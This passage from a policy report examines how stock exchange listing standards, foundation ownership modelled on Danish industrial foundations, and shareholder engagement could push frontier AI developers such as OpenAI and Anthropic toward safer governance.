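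Independent data are much more limited. PortfolioSavvy, which compiles investors' filings, lists 236 institutions that together held 48% of Asana's shares at the end of 2025. Vanguard held the most, at 7.6%, and its index funds would hold the shares wherever Asana listed. These figures cover a single date, so they can't show whether shareholders became more patient. To test that, a researcher would need to compare how long investors kept their shares before and after August 2021, both at Asana and at similar companies.

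Even good data on four companies would be weak evidence of how listing on LTSE affects them. Suppose listing raises a company's research spending by two percentage points of revenue, but spending at any one company typically changes by four points over the same period for unrelated reasons. The typical error in the average of four companies is 4/√4, or two points, so the expected t-statistic is 1. Reaching 2 would take sixteen companies, and at the present rate of about one a year, LTSE would not have that many until the late 2030s.

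LTSE's *Realize Your Company’s Long-Term Vision* also cites an outside study that associates strong attention to stakeholders with a 3.5% higher company value. Studies like this cover companies in general. They give some reason to think the policies describe good habits, but they can't show that publishing the policies on an exchange produces those habits.

### The AI safety standards

The proposed AI standards would add outside checks, which the original policies lack. Companies would be subject to an annual independent examination and public reporting on their AI risk policies and safeguards, according to the exchange's announcement, carried by Traders Magazine as *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

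An exchange's listing standards bind only the companies it lists, so unless a frontier developer joins, they would apply to companies like Asana, Bladex and ThredUp. Examining a frontier developer would take different skills and far more access than examining a bank. A bank examiner might ask whether the bank's AI wrongly rejects loans, but an examiner at a frontier developer would have to ask whether thieves could copy a model or whether it could help someone make a weapon.

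A rule that requires an examination of "policies and safeguards" could also mean very different things. Suppose a developer's policy is to test each model for dangerous abilities "where appropriate". A company that tested nothing could pass if the examiner checks only whether staff followed the policy, but it would fail if the examiner also judges whether the policy is adequate. A developer can also release several models between yearly examinations. An examination before each major release would cost more, but the company could still change its plans in response.

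A public list of unrepaired security flaws would help thieves, so a company could publish the number and severity of its flaws immediately and the details after repairing them. If a company fails its examination, keeping it listed and publishing the failure would be better than delisting it, because delisting would end the examinations and public reports just when investors most needed them.

The SEC next publishes the proposed rule and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, it must approve the rule, reject it or begin formal proceedings. It can extend this deadline to 90 days, as an SEC (2024) notice about another LTSE proposal explains, and formal proceedings can extend the total to 240 days. If the SEC published the AI proposal on 15 December 2026, the first deadline would be 29 January 2027 and the last possible one would be 12 August. Delays are common even for minor matters.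 For example, the SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2026) gave it more time to consider which free services LTSE may offer to listed companies.

The proposal could also meet a legal objection. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's board diversity rules because the SEC had not shown that they were related to the purposes of the law it administers. LTSE would have to argue that AI safety standards protect investors and fair markets. Anthropic's prospectus helps with that argument because it warns investors at length about losses from AI accidents. But standards that focus more on investors' losses would cover less of the harm to everyone else.

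AI developers have also promised audits without involving a stock exchange. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan in September 2026 that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

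The White House plan covers the companies that matter most, but they are only morally obliged to follow it. LTSE's standards would bind companies that joined, but none of these developers has joined. If the White House audits go ahead, the same auditors could also carry out the LTSE examination, which would remove much of its cost. A developer that joined LTSE would then mainly be taking on a duty to report to the public.

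### Why AI developers list on Nasdaq

Anthropic could not have gone public on LTSE alone in November 2026, because the exchange was taking only dual listings. The company also needed a listing on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, which had a near duopoly on US listings in 2018, according to McCrank. Alphabet has been listed on Nasdaq since Google went public in 2004, sixteen years before LTSE opened.

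The Nasdaq-100 index includes only companies listed on Nasdaq, so listing there will also bring Anthropic the index-fund buying described earlier. LTSE tries to attract companies with free services, according to PolicyRisk's *LTSE Hands Out Freebies to Lure Long-Term Stock Companies*, but these are unlikely to be worth as much to a large developer as billions of dollars of demand for its shares. Nasdaq's rules let Anthropic's founders keep control through a special share, but founder-controlled companies can also list on the New York Stock Exchange, so this doesn't explain why Anthropic preferred Nasdaq.

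A developer could still add LTSE as a second exchange. Anthropic could apply now, and OpenAI could plan for it before listing in 2027. Either would first need to check that a second listing would not disqualify it from a Nasdaq index. The fees would be trivial for companies of this size, so the main burden would be submitting to the examination and publishing the results.

### Whether joining would make a developer safer

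Executives may skip safety measures because buyers of the shares can't tell a careful company from a careless one, as the first section explained. A listing with strict examinations could reveal the difference. For this to work, joining has to cost a careless company more than it gains:

**Cost of joining for a careful developer < gain from investors' trust < cost of joining for a careless developer**

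LTSE's present policies fail this test. Writing five documents is about as easy for a careless developer as for a careful one, so investors couldn't use the documents to tell them apart. Investors would learn more from an examination, because a careless developer would have to fix its security before it could pass.

The $1 billion measure that prevents a loss to the imaginary developer itself in year six was worth $1.49 billion at a 5% discount rate, but managers who discounted at 20% refused to pay for it. If an examiner confirmed that the measure was in place, and investors used the 5% rate, the company's market value would rise by up to $1.49 billion straight away. Even impatient managers would then have a reason to spend the $1 billion, so in this case the examination would make the company safer.

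Listing does less to prevent harm to outsiders. The $3 billion measure against a $5 trillion disaster was worth at most $2 billion to the owners, so investors would pay no more than that for proof that a developer had adopted it. A developer that had already paid for the measure out of principle would list and benefit from the higher share price, but one that hadn't would stay away, leaving the public no safer.

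LTSE describes itself as an exclusive exchange for the top 10–15% of public companies, which comes close to describing what critics of voluntary standards call selection. If it admits only companies that were already careful, their later good results can't be credited to the exchange.

Companies can also leave the exchange. A developer that expected a damaging report could withdraw first and give the same reason Twilio gave, that it was saving money. Investors might treat any departure as a warning, but they would have trouble telling whether the company was cutting costs or hiding something. To make its commitment credible, a developer could sign a ten-year contract with the examiner, including a duty to publish, so that the examinations would continue even if it left.

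Competition between exchanges can also loosen rules. The day before LTSE announced its AI standards, the Texas Stock Exchange filed proposals that would let companies create shares with unequal votes after listing and would require fewer shareholder votes on acquisitions, according to Traders Magazine's *Texas Stock Exchange Files Proposed Rules to Raise IPO Standards* (2026). The Texas exchange also presents its package as raising standards for new listings. If exchanges compete for founders who want fewer constraints, a strict exchange will probably remain small.

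A small exchange could still be useful for testing rules. If one mid-sized AI company went through two or three examinations, other exchanges and the SEC could see how much the examinations cost and whether the public reports revealed anything. The SEC could then apply the parts that worked to listed companies on every exchange.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose disclosure rules for all listed companies. They examined more than 7,800 company announcements about AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. They want the SEC to explain which AI risks companies must disclose, require prompt reports of AI incidents and add a permanent section on AI to annual reports. Developers could not escape these duties by listing on another exchange. But the proposal covers only risks that matter to investors,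 and it would not apply to OpenAI until the company listed. Most US brokers have to join FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's supervision. A similar body for frontier developers could cover private companies and harm to the public, but a law would have to make membership compulsory.

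## Putting a foundation in control

A company can leave a stock exchange and most investors can eventually sell, so a founder who wants a more lasting arrangement can hand control to an industrial foundation. This is a nonprofit body, usually charitable, that owns a controlling stake in a business. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

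### How an industrial foundation works

The founder gives shares to the foundation and, under Danish law, can never take them back. The foundation has no owners and no members, so nobody can sell it or claim its profits. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) notes that people sometimes call these bodies "self-owning institutions". The foundation's board uses the votes attached to the shares to choose the company's directors, and it can reinvest the dividends or give them away. When a board member leaves, the others usually pick the replacement.

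A foundation's charter sets out what the board must do with its votes and money. Under the Hempel Foundation's charter, which is typical, the foundation's first purpose is to secure the future of the Hempel companies, and the remaining profits go to charity.

Board members in Hansmann and Thomsen's data earned about $13,000 a year on average, with no shares or bonuses. Their average age was 64, so few were trying to impress a future employer. Standard economic theory predicts that such people will supervise a company badly, because outsiders can't dismiss them and they gain nothing when it does well.

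Foundations vary widely in who appoints the board and where the money goes. At the drug company Novo Nordisk, the foundation holds most of the votes while other investors own most of the shares. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewer since 1882. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns most of the shares but a separate trust holds most of the votes, so the people who give the money away don't run the business. According to *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), the foundation that owns the optics company Zeiss uses its income to meet the company's capital needs, share surpluses with employees and support research.

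### How foundation-owned companies behave

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. The table gives the differences after adjusting for size, profitability and industry.

| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family companies |
|---|---|---|
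| Share of assets that owners' money pays for, rather than debt | 11 percentage points higher | 6 points higher |
| Senior managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per company | 0.03 fewer |
| Chance of closing or being taken over | Lower | No clear difference |
| Long-termism score, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

The long-termism score combines measures of investment, employment and financing. The 0.012 difference is tiny against an average score of 0.46, and it came mostly from financing. Foundation-owned companies scored lower than other large companies on investment. In these data, patience therefore consists mainly of low debt and stable ownership, with little sign of extra investment.

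Management at foundation-owned companies was stable, but after a loss-making year, managers left about as often as they did at other companies.

Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, matched 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with similar companies under other owners. Sales at the foundation-owned companies grew 2.33% less a year, and the gap was widest among the fastest-growing companies. Block and Fathollahi think foundations avoid very fast growth because it can endanger a company's survival.

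The evidence on profit is mixed. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) found that foundation-owned companies had lower returns but higher productivity than other Danish companies between 2000 and 2012. Schröder and Thomsen studied listed companies in many countries from 2001 to 2020 and found that the foundation-owned ones earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets than similar companies. These results at least count against the prediction that foundation boards will ruin the companies they control.

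A frontier AI developer would be an unusual company for a foundation to own. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits businesses that can fund much of their growth from profits, because a foundation that wants to keep control is reluctant to issue new shares. OpenAI has instead relied heavily on selling new shares.

### Whether strong companies simply get foundations

Founders rarely put a failing company under a foundation's control, so foundation-owned companies were probably better than average before the foundation took over. This selection affects the survival figures most. Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. But a typical founder creates the foundation when the company is about 30 years old, and companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned.

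Starting the comparison at age 30 removes some of this advantage. Of the companies that reached 30, 70% of the foundation-owned ones and 20% of the others reached 60. But a company that came under foundation ownership at 45 still had to survive until then to count as foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders who already plan far ahead may choose foundations, and that their study can't separate this from any effect of the foundation itself.

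Hansmann and Thomsen reply that a company's head start should fade. Half of the foundations in their sample had controlled their companies for more than fifty years, a long time for a founder's good management to keep producing profits. However, a careful company culture might last that long.

Some Danish companies came under foundation control without a founder choosing it. A 1988 law let savings associations become listed banks controlled by new foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations' directors. Hansmann and Thomsen don't say how many similar banks without foundations survived, so the structure may not be at fault. But the episode suggests that foundation control alone does not make a company careful.

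Industrial foundations also helped pay for much of this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) discloses grants from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This is a reason to want studies by people with other funding, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### How far the foundation should stand from the company

The foundation boards at the failed banks were also largely supervising themselves, because the law originally required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board. Denmark dropped that requirement in 2011.

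Hansmann and Thomsen tested whether distance matters at 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They gave each foundation a point for each of these features:

- no more than two directors in common with the company
- an office at a different address
- other shareholders in the company, whether private or on the stock exchange (one point for either)
- control of more than one company
- a general charitable purpose

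Each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%. Returns were highest where one or two people sat on both boards, higher than where none did, perhaps because those people kept the foundation informed without dominating it.

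Profit could also cause distance, since a successful company can more easily pay for a second office or attract outside shareholders. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this and found that distance scores from 1998 predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. The link between distance and profit disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time, but the scores changed so little in those years that this test could hardly have found one.

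Companies with more distant foundations also replaced their chief executives more often, especially when profits were low. This is a plausible reason for the better returns, because people find it easier to dismiss a chief executive whose decisions they didn't approve. The same should apply to safety. A director who voted to release a model is badly placed to judge later whether the release was reckless. Nobody has tested this, though, since the study measured profits, not accidents.

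### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

By 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price was far below its 2024 peak. In August, the company appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to help revive sales of its drug Wegovy, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*.

The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how much the board should change. According to the directors' account, quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), they had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the directors called a shareholder meeting to elect a new board.

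They announced this on 21 October, and the meeting took place on 14 November. The chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen chair. He had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and also chaired the foundation.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation held 77% of the votes, so nobody could have stopped it from electing new directors. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and the Californian pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors. Both are patient investors, so sharing a long horizon didn't make shareholders agree on which board was better.

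The timing looks like a reaction to bad results. A foundation thinking decades ahead might have questioned the company's strategy while Wegovy was still selling well. But a patient owner should also act when a company loses its lead, and a foundation that can't easily sell its shares has more reason to do so than most shareholders. Better evidence of the foundation's horizon than the date of the vote will be whether the new board accepts several years of lower profits to develop new drugs or cuts research to restore profits quickly.

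Sørensen seemed uneasy about the arrangement too. He planned to stay as chair for two to three years and told investors that this was not the governance "that we want for the future", according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*. Sharing one director is within the range that Hansmann and Thomsen found best, but someone who chairs both boards has to judge their own work.

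The most important detail for an AI developer is that the foundation acted in response to Novo Nordisk's falling sales and share price, which everyone could see. A developer that neglected security might have a rising share price and rising sales until the theft happened, so a foundation that waited for them to fall would act too late.

### The OpenAI Foundation compared with a Danish one

Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation has the basic power to appoint the directors of a company in which other investors own most of the shares. The table compares its position in late 2026 with that of a typical Danish foundation.

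| Feature | Danish industrial foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of control | A majority of votes | A special class of share, Class N, that appoints the directors |
| Economic stake | Often the whole company | About 26% in October 2025, before later share sales |
| Main purpose | Usually to continue the company | To ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity |
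| Directors in common | On average, 55% of the foundation's board | 9 of the foundation's 11 members |
| Giving up control | The charter often forbids it | The Foundation's board can decide to |
| Power over safety | Through the directors it elects | Also through its own safety committee |
| Supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

A foundation's purpose is the most promising way it differs from other owners. Its charter can require it to count harm to outsiders, which patience alone doesn't make owners do. Suppose a foundation owned 26% of the imaginary $400 billion developer, which was considering the $3 billion measure against a $5 trillion harm. The foundation would bear $780 million of the cost and receive at most $520 million of the owners' benefit. An ordinary investor with the same stake would vote no, but a foundation with a duty to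 humanity should also count the rest of the $25 billion benefit to society and vote yes.

OpenAI's mission is open to interpretation, however. Directors could cite it to justify delaying a dangerous model, or hurrying so that a less careful rival doesn't develop the technology first.

**Power over directors.** The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power" to appoint OpenAI's directors. It also gives the board power to remove them, but without the word "sole", so other shareholders may have some say in removals. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control. A Danish founder would probably have tried to prevent that in the charter. Most of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board.

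Legal power may also be hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, he returned within days because most of the staff threatened to leave. Novo Nordisk's foundation faced no such revolt when it replaced the company's directors.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can even stop the release of a model, according to the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' interests. This goes well beyond the Danish model, where a foundation usually has to persuade or replace the company's directors. The Foundation can also intervene before the share price falls, provided that the committee sees test results in time and is willing to act on them.

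Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) also sit on the company's board, far above the quarter or less that worked best in Denmark. The attorneys general required the Foundation to add a director who does not sit on the company's board within a year of the agreement. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card, a website critical of OpenAI, calls this the bare minimum. Christiano and Zico Kolter are the only members who sit solely on the Foundation's board, so they can raise objections but can't outvote the other nine.

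The Danish supervisory authority checks that a foundation obeys the law and its charter but can't intervene in business decisions. It can remove board members only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case. The US attorneys general have been more demanding. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general wanted OpenAI's safety mission to take priority over its financial interests and made the Foundation's control a condition of not objecting to the company's restructuring. It is less certain how closely either office can follow technical decisions from week to week.

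### The Foundation's need for money

A Danish foundation can usually cover its spending with dividends. A developer that is still raising money to grow is unlikely to pay any, so the OpenAI Foundation will probably have to sell shares to fund large programmes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of the total. To spend even 1% a year, it would need $1.67 billion in cash.

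The Foundation depends on a single company, which gives it a reason to want that company to grow, even though its directors can't keep the money. The OpenAI Foundation states that one of its main programmes is life sciences and curing diseases. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would have about $8 billion less for such work, roughly 200 times what it gave away in 2025. A director who wants to cure diseases could find it hard to give up that much money for a small reduction in risk.

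Selling shares would ease this conflict, and the Foundation would keep control. But a foundation about to make a large sale has the same short-term interest in the share price as an executive whose shares are about to vest. Small sales on fixed dates would largely avoid this problem.

A trust with votes but no economic stake, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, loses nothing when a safety delay lowers the share price. It also receives no dividends, so it needs someone else to pay for its staff and advisers.

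### Choosing the terms

A founder or regulator who wants a foundation to control an AI developer has to settle at least the following terms.

| Choice | A version that could work | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A special share that appoints and removes most directors, however many new shares the company issues | Investors gain control as the company raises money |
| Charter | Public safety comes before growth, and giving up control needs a court's consent | A later board trades the purpose for money |
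| Shared directors | One or two | Directors judge their own decisions |
| Outside supervision | An official who can inspect records and remove directors | A bad board stays in power indefinitely |
| Diversification | The foundation sells a fixed percentage of its shares each year | Its programmes depend on the developer's share price |
| Information | The foundation employs safety staff who can see test results | It learns about danger only after an accident |

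A US founder would also need legal advice about how many of the company's voting shares the foundation could own. Hansmann and Thomsen explain that a 1969 tax law prevents private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares, which is why the Danish model is rare in the United States.

The charter is hard to write because it has to last. Block and Fathollahi note that in Germany, changing a charter after the founder's death is extremely difficult. That protects the foundation's purpose, but a charter written in 2026 that required particular safety tests could soon force the board to run useless ones. It would be better for the charter to set the order of priorities and let the board choose the tests, with an outside examiner checking whether they are adequate.

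Supervision also has to last. An attorney general has the most influence when a company needs permission, as OpenAI did in October 2025. A charter could recreate that influence by requiring the supervisor's approval for any later step that weakens the foundation, such as replacing the safety committee or giving up the foundation's special shares.

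## Using shareholder engagement to press for AI governance

Most shareholders in an AI developer can try to influence it by writing to the company, meeting its directors and voting, which investors call engagement. They can't put a foundation in charge of the company or rewrite its executives' contracts. The board can usually refuse what they ask for, so much depends on whether it has a reason to listen.

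### What a stewardship code asks of investors

Stewardship is investors' use of votes and dialogue to influence the companies they own. A stewardship code sets out how pension funds and asset managers should do this and report on it. The UK's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issued its first code in 2010 and rewrote it for 2026. The FRC says the code has nearly 300 signatories, who manage about £50 trillion. Japan has had a code since 2014 and revised it in 2025.

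| | UK, 2020 | UK, 2026 | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Long-term value for clients, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society" | "Long-term sustainable value" for clients | Better medium- and long-term returns for clients, through companies' sustainable growth |
| Principles for investors | 12 | 6 | 7, plus one for firms that serve investors |
| Reporting | One full report a year | Policies every four years, activities every year | Comply with each principle or explain why not |
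| Engagement | Separate principles for engaging, working with other investors and escalating | One principle for all of these | Investors should tell a company how many of its shares they hold if it asks |

In *2026 FRC Stewardship Code*, ShareSoc, which represents individual shareholders, welcomed the UK's shorter definition of stewardship. It argues that many people thought the old wording conflicted with a manager's duty to act in clients' financial interests. Companies complained that managers questioned them on minor issues just to fill a report. PRI, a network of responsible investors, notes that the new code's introduction still covers sustainability risks.

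A manager who asks an AI developer about theft of its models is clearly practising stewardship under either version of the UK Stewardship Code, because a theft could cost clients money. The 2026 wording gives less support to a manager who asks about harm that falls entirely on people outside the portfolio.

The codes are voluntary. Signatories choose which companies to approach, what to ask and how hard to press, and they can vote as they like. Existing UK signatories stay on the list in 2026 without an immediate assessment of their reports, as Mondaq's *New UK Stewardship Code 2026 published by the Financial Reporting Council* explains. A manager could sign a code, report at length on its talks with oil companies, and hold Alphabet shares for years without asking about AI.

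### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a pension fund wants a developer to publish how many serious security flaws outside auditors found each year, and how many of them it fixed within 90 days. The fund would usually raise the request privately at first and become more confrontational if the company refused.

| Step | Main cost | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the issue | Time of someone who understands AI security | A request that outsiders can check |
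| Write | Very little | A specific answer |
| Meet directors | Staff time and preparation | A plan with a date |
| File a resolution | Legal advice, and a stake held for long enough | The company acts, often before the vote |
| Vote against directors | Almost nothing, though the company may become less open | The board changes its policy or its members |
| Sell | Trading costs and all future influence | A lower share price that worries the board |

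Under US rules, a shareholder can file a resolution after holding $25,000 of shares for one year or $2,000 for three. Most resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. Investors often withdraw a resolution once the company agrees to part of it, so vote counts leave out some successes. Filing can also become expensive if the company sues. In 2024, ExxonMobil sued two investors over a climate resolution, and they withdrew it.

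Large investors face another legal risk. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor that owns more than 5% of a company might have to make fuller disclosures if it pressed its demands too hard, for example by threatening to vote against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly paused their meetings with companies.

Some investors measure progress in stages: the company hears the concern, accepts that it is a problem, adopts a plan and carries it out. This is more useful than counting meetings. The pension fund should claim success only when the developer publishes the figures. Even then, the developer becomes safer only if publishing them leads it to fix more flaws.

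In theory, selling is the weakest step. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used a model to show that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care at least slightly about harm to others. Selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal, because otherwise less concerned investors buy the shares. Voting works in the model because a majority of investors can decide what the company does, but they can't do that at a founder-controlled developer.

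### What AI resolutions asked for, and who supported them

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have received most of the AI resolutions that shareholders have voted on. In 2026 the number of these resolutions at the three companies reached double digits for the first time, but average support fell to 7.6%, from 21.4% in 2024 and 9.8% in 2025, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how investors should vote. Support for shareholder resolutions in general has fallen much less. At the 150 largest Silicon Valley companies, it averaged 20.4% in 2024 and 18.0% in 2025, according to Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025).

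Founders' votes make these results look worse than they are. To estimate what other shareholders wanted, assume that all the insiders' special shares voted against the resolution:

**Outside support = votes for ÷ (all votes cast − insiders' votes)**

At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, a resolution on AI training data received 1.51 billion of about 12.37 billion votes, or 12%. Insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares, which carry 8.36 billion votes. Excluding those votes, support was about 38%. The Alphabet estimates below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The Meta estimates assume that the founder, who holds 60.8% of the votes, opposed each resolution and that 92% of all possible votes were cast.

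| Company | Request in 2026 | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet | Explain how it will meet climate goals as data centres use more power | 7.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
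| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta | Report on risks from misuse of data in AI | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Meta | Explain how it will meet climate goals given AI's energy use | 6.9% | About 20% |
| Amazon | Explain how it will meet climate goals given AI's energy use | 18.4% | No founder control |

None of these resolutions would have passed even without the founders' votes. By contrast, a resolution to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31% of the vote overall and an estimated 96% of the vote from outside shareholders. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want more voting power, but only a minority would use it to demand these AI reports.

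At companies without a controlling founder, support depends heavily on what a resolution asks for. At Microsoft, more than a third of votes in December 2024 backed a resolution on how the company obtains data for AI. At IBM, an AI resolution got 2.4% in 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard*. A proposal for an AI advisory council of workers at Amazon got 0.001%. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The audit committee resolution at Alphabet may also have failed because such committees already have a lot to do.

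None of Alphabet's AI resolutions in 2026 covered stolen models or catastrophic misuse, so the votes are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a well-drafted request on either subject. A request for security audit figures might win more support than most, since a theft threatens the company's own profits.

Boards usually reply that they already publish enough. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gave that answer to the 2026 climate resolution, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Alphabet opposed the audit committee resolution partly because it had created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new committee as the one case where a resolution might have influenced the company before the vote. A lawsuit is more likely to have been the cause, because Alphabet had agreed earlier in 2025 to create such a committee to settle a case in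 which shareholders blamed its leaders for antitrust violations.

### How SEC changes affect resolutions

A US company that wanted to leave a shareholder resolution off its ballot used to ask SEC staff whether they would object. In November 2025, the staff stopped answering most of these requests for the 2026 proxy season, so companies had to decide for themselves and accept the risk of a lawsuit.

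Amazon's experience suggests that this weakened shareholders' position. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve resolutions. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of those went to a vote. One company's results don't establish a trend. Lawyers at Mayer Brown also warned in *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) that the season was too unusual to be a reliable guide to later ones.

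Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a resolution. Under the SEC's rule, a company can exclude a resolution that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it got less than 15% of the vote the last time. Alphabet's training-data resolution got 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, so Alphabet could probably exclude it in 2027, even though an estimated 38% of outside votes supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* interprets the thresholds differently and expects the resolution to be eligible for resubmission.

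### What large investors and their advisers expect

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its views on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their companies use it, and manage its risks. The British asset manager Legal & General wants companies to name a director or committee to oversee AI, and to assess the risks of AI products throughout each product's life. Both investors backed a 2024 resolution asking Apple to report on its use of AI. The resolution won more than a third of the votes.

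These expectations are general enough to apply to a bank or a shop. A frontier developer could have a responsible committee, a published policy and a risk assessment, and still protect its models badly. A shareholder in such a developer would need additional expectations covering model theft, dangerous-capability tests and the power to stop a release.

Glass Lewis added a policy on AI oversight in 2025. Under it, the firm may recommend voting against the directors responsible for poor oversight, but generally only after that oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. This is too late if a disaster destroys the company, and the policy doesn't cover harm that falls only on outsiders.

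Proxy advisers seem to influence shareholder votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that results differed sharply depending on what ISS, one of the two large advisers, recommended, though ISS may partly be predicting what investors already want. Glass Lewis, the other large adviser, has said that from 2027 it will stop giving all clients a single standard recommendation, so filers will have to persuade more investors one by one.

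### Whether engagement works

The best-known study of shareholder engagement is *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li. It examined 2,152 engagements on environmental, social and governance issues between one large investor and 613 US companies from 1999 to 2009. About 18% succeeded. In the year after a successful engagement, the company's shares returned about 7 percentage points more than expected. Unsuccessful engagements had no clear effect on returns, which suggests that they did not harm shareholders.

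The investor chose which companies to approach and recorded whether it had succeeded. A company may also be more willing to agree when business is going well, so good news could explain both the agreement and the higher returns. An 18% success rate is still respectable for such an inexpensive method, but granting most of the requests cost far less than delaying a frontier model would.

*Coordinated Engagements*, a later paper by Dimson and his co-authors, studied investors who worked together through an international network. It found that having one investor lead with others in support was effective, and that investors were more likely to lead when the company was in their own country and they had more money in it. For an AI developer, this suggests having a large US pension fund lead, with foreign sovereign funds in support.

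*ESG Shareholder Engagement and Downside Risk* (2024), by Andreas Hoepner, Ioannis Oikonomou and colleagues, found that companies' risk of large share-price losses fell after shareholder engagement, mainly when the engagement was on environmental topics such as climate change. The companies whose risk fell most also had fewer environmental incidents afterwards. This is the best evidence that engagement can reduce actual harm, though outsiders can see a chemical spill much more easily than a weakness in an AI developer's security.

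Shareholder resolutions may have some effect even when they fail. *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon, 2016) examined 2,665 of them and found that companies tended to improve on the issue raised, although almost no resolution won a majority. But 58% of the resolutions concerned issues with little bearing on the company's finances, and the companies that received these resolutions later lost value. Critics of engagement can fairly cite this as evidence that activists sometimes waste shareholders' money.

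Another criticism, from Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst's *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), is that the largest index managers employ very few stewardship staff for the thousands of companies in their portfolios and have no private discussions with most of those companies. As the section on fund managers explained, the managers earn almost nothing from doing more.

### The campaign to delay Anthropic's listing

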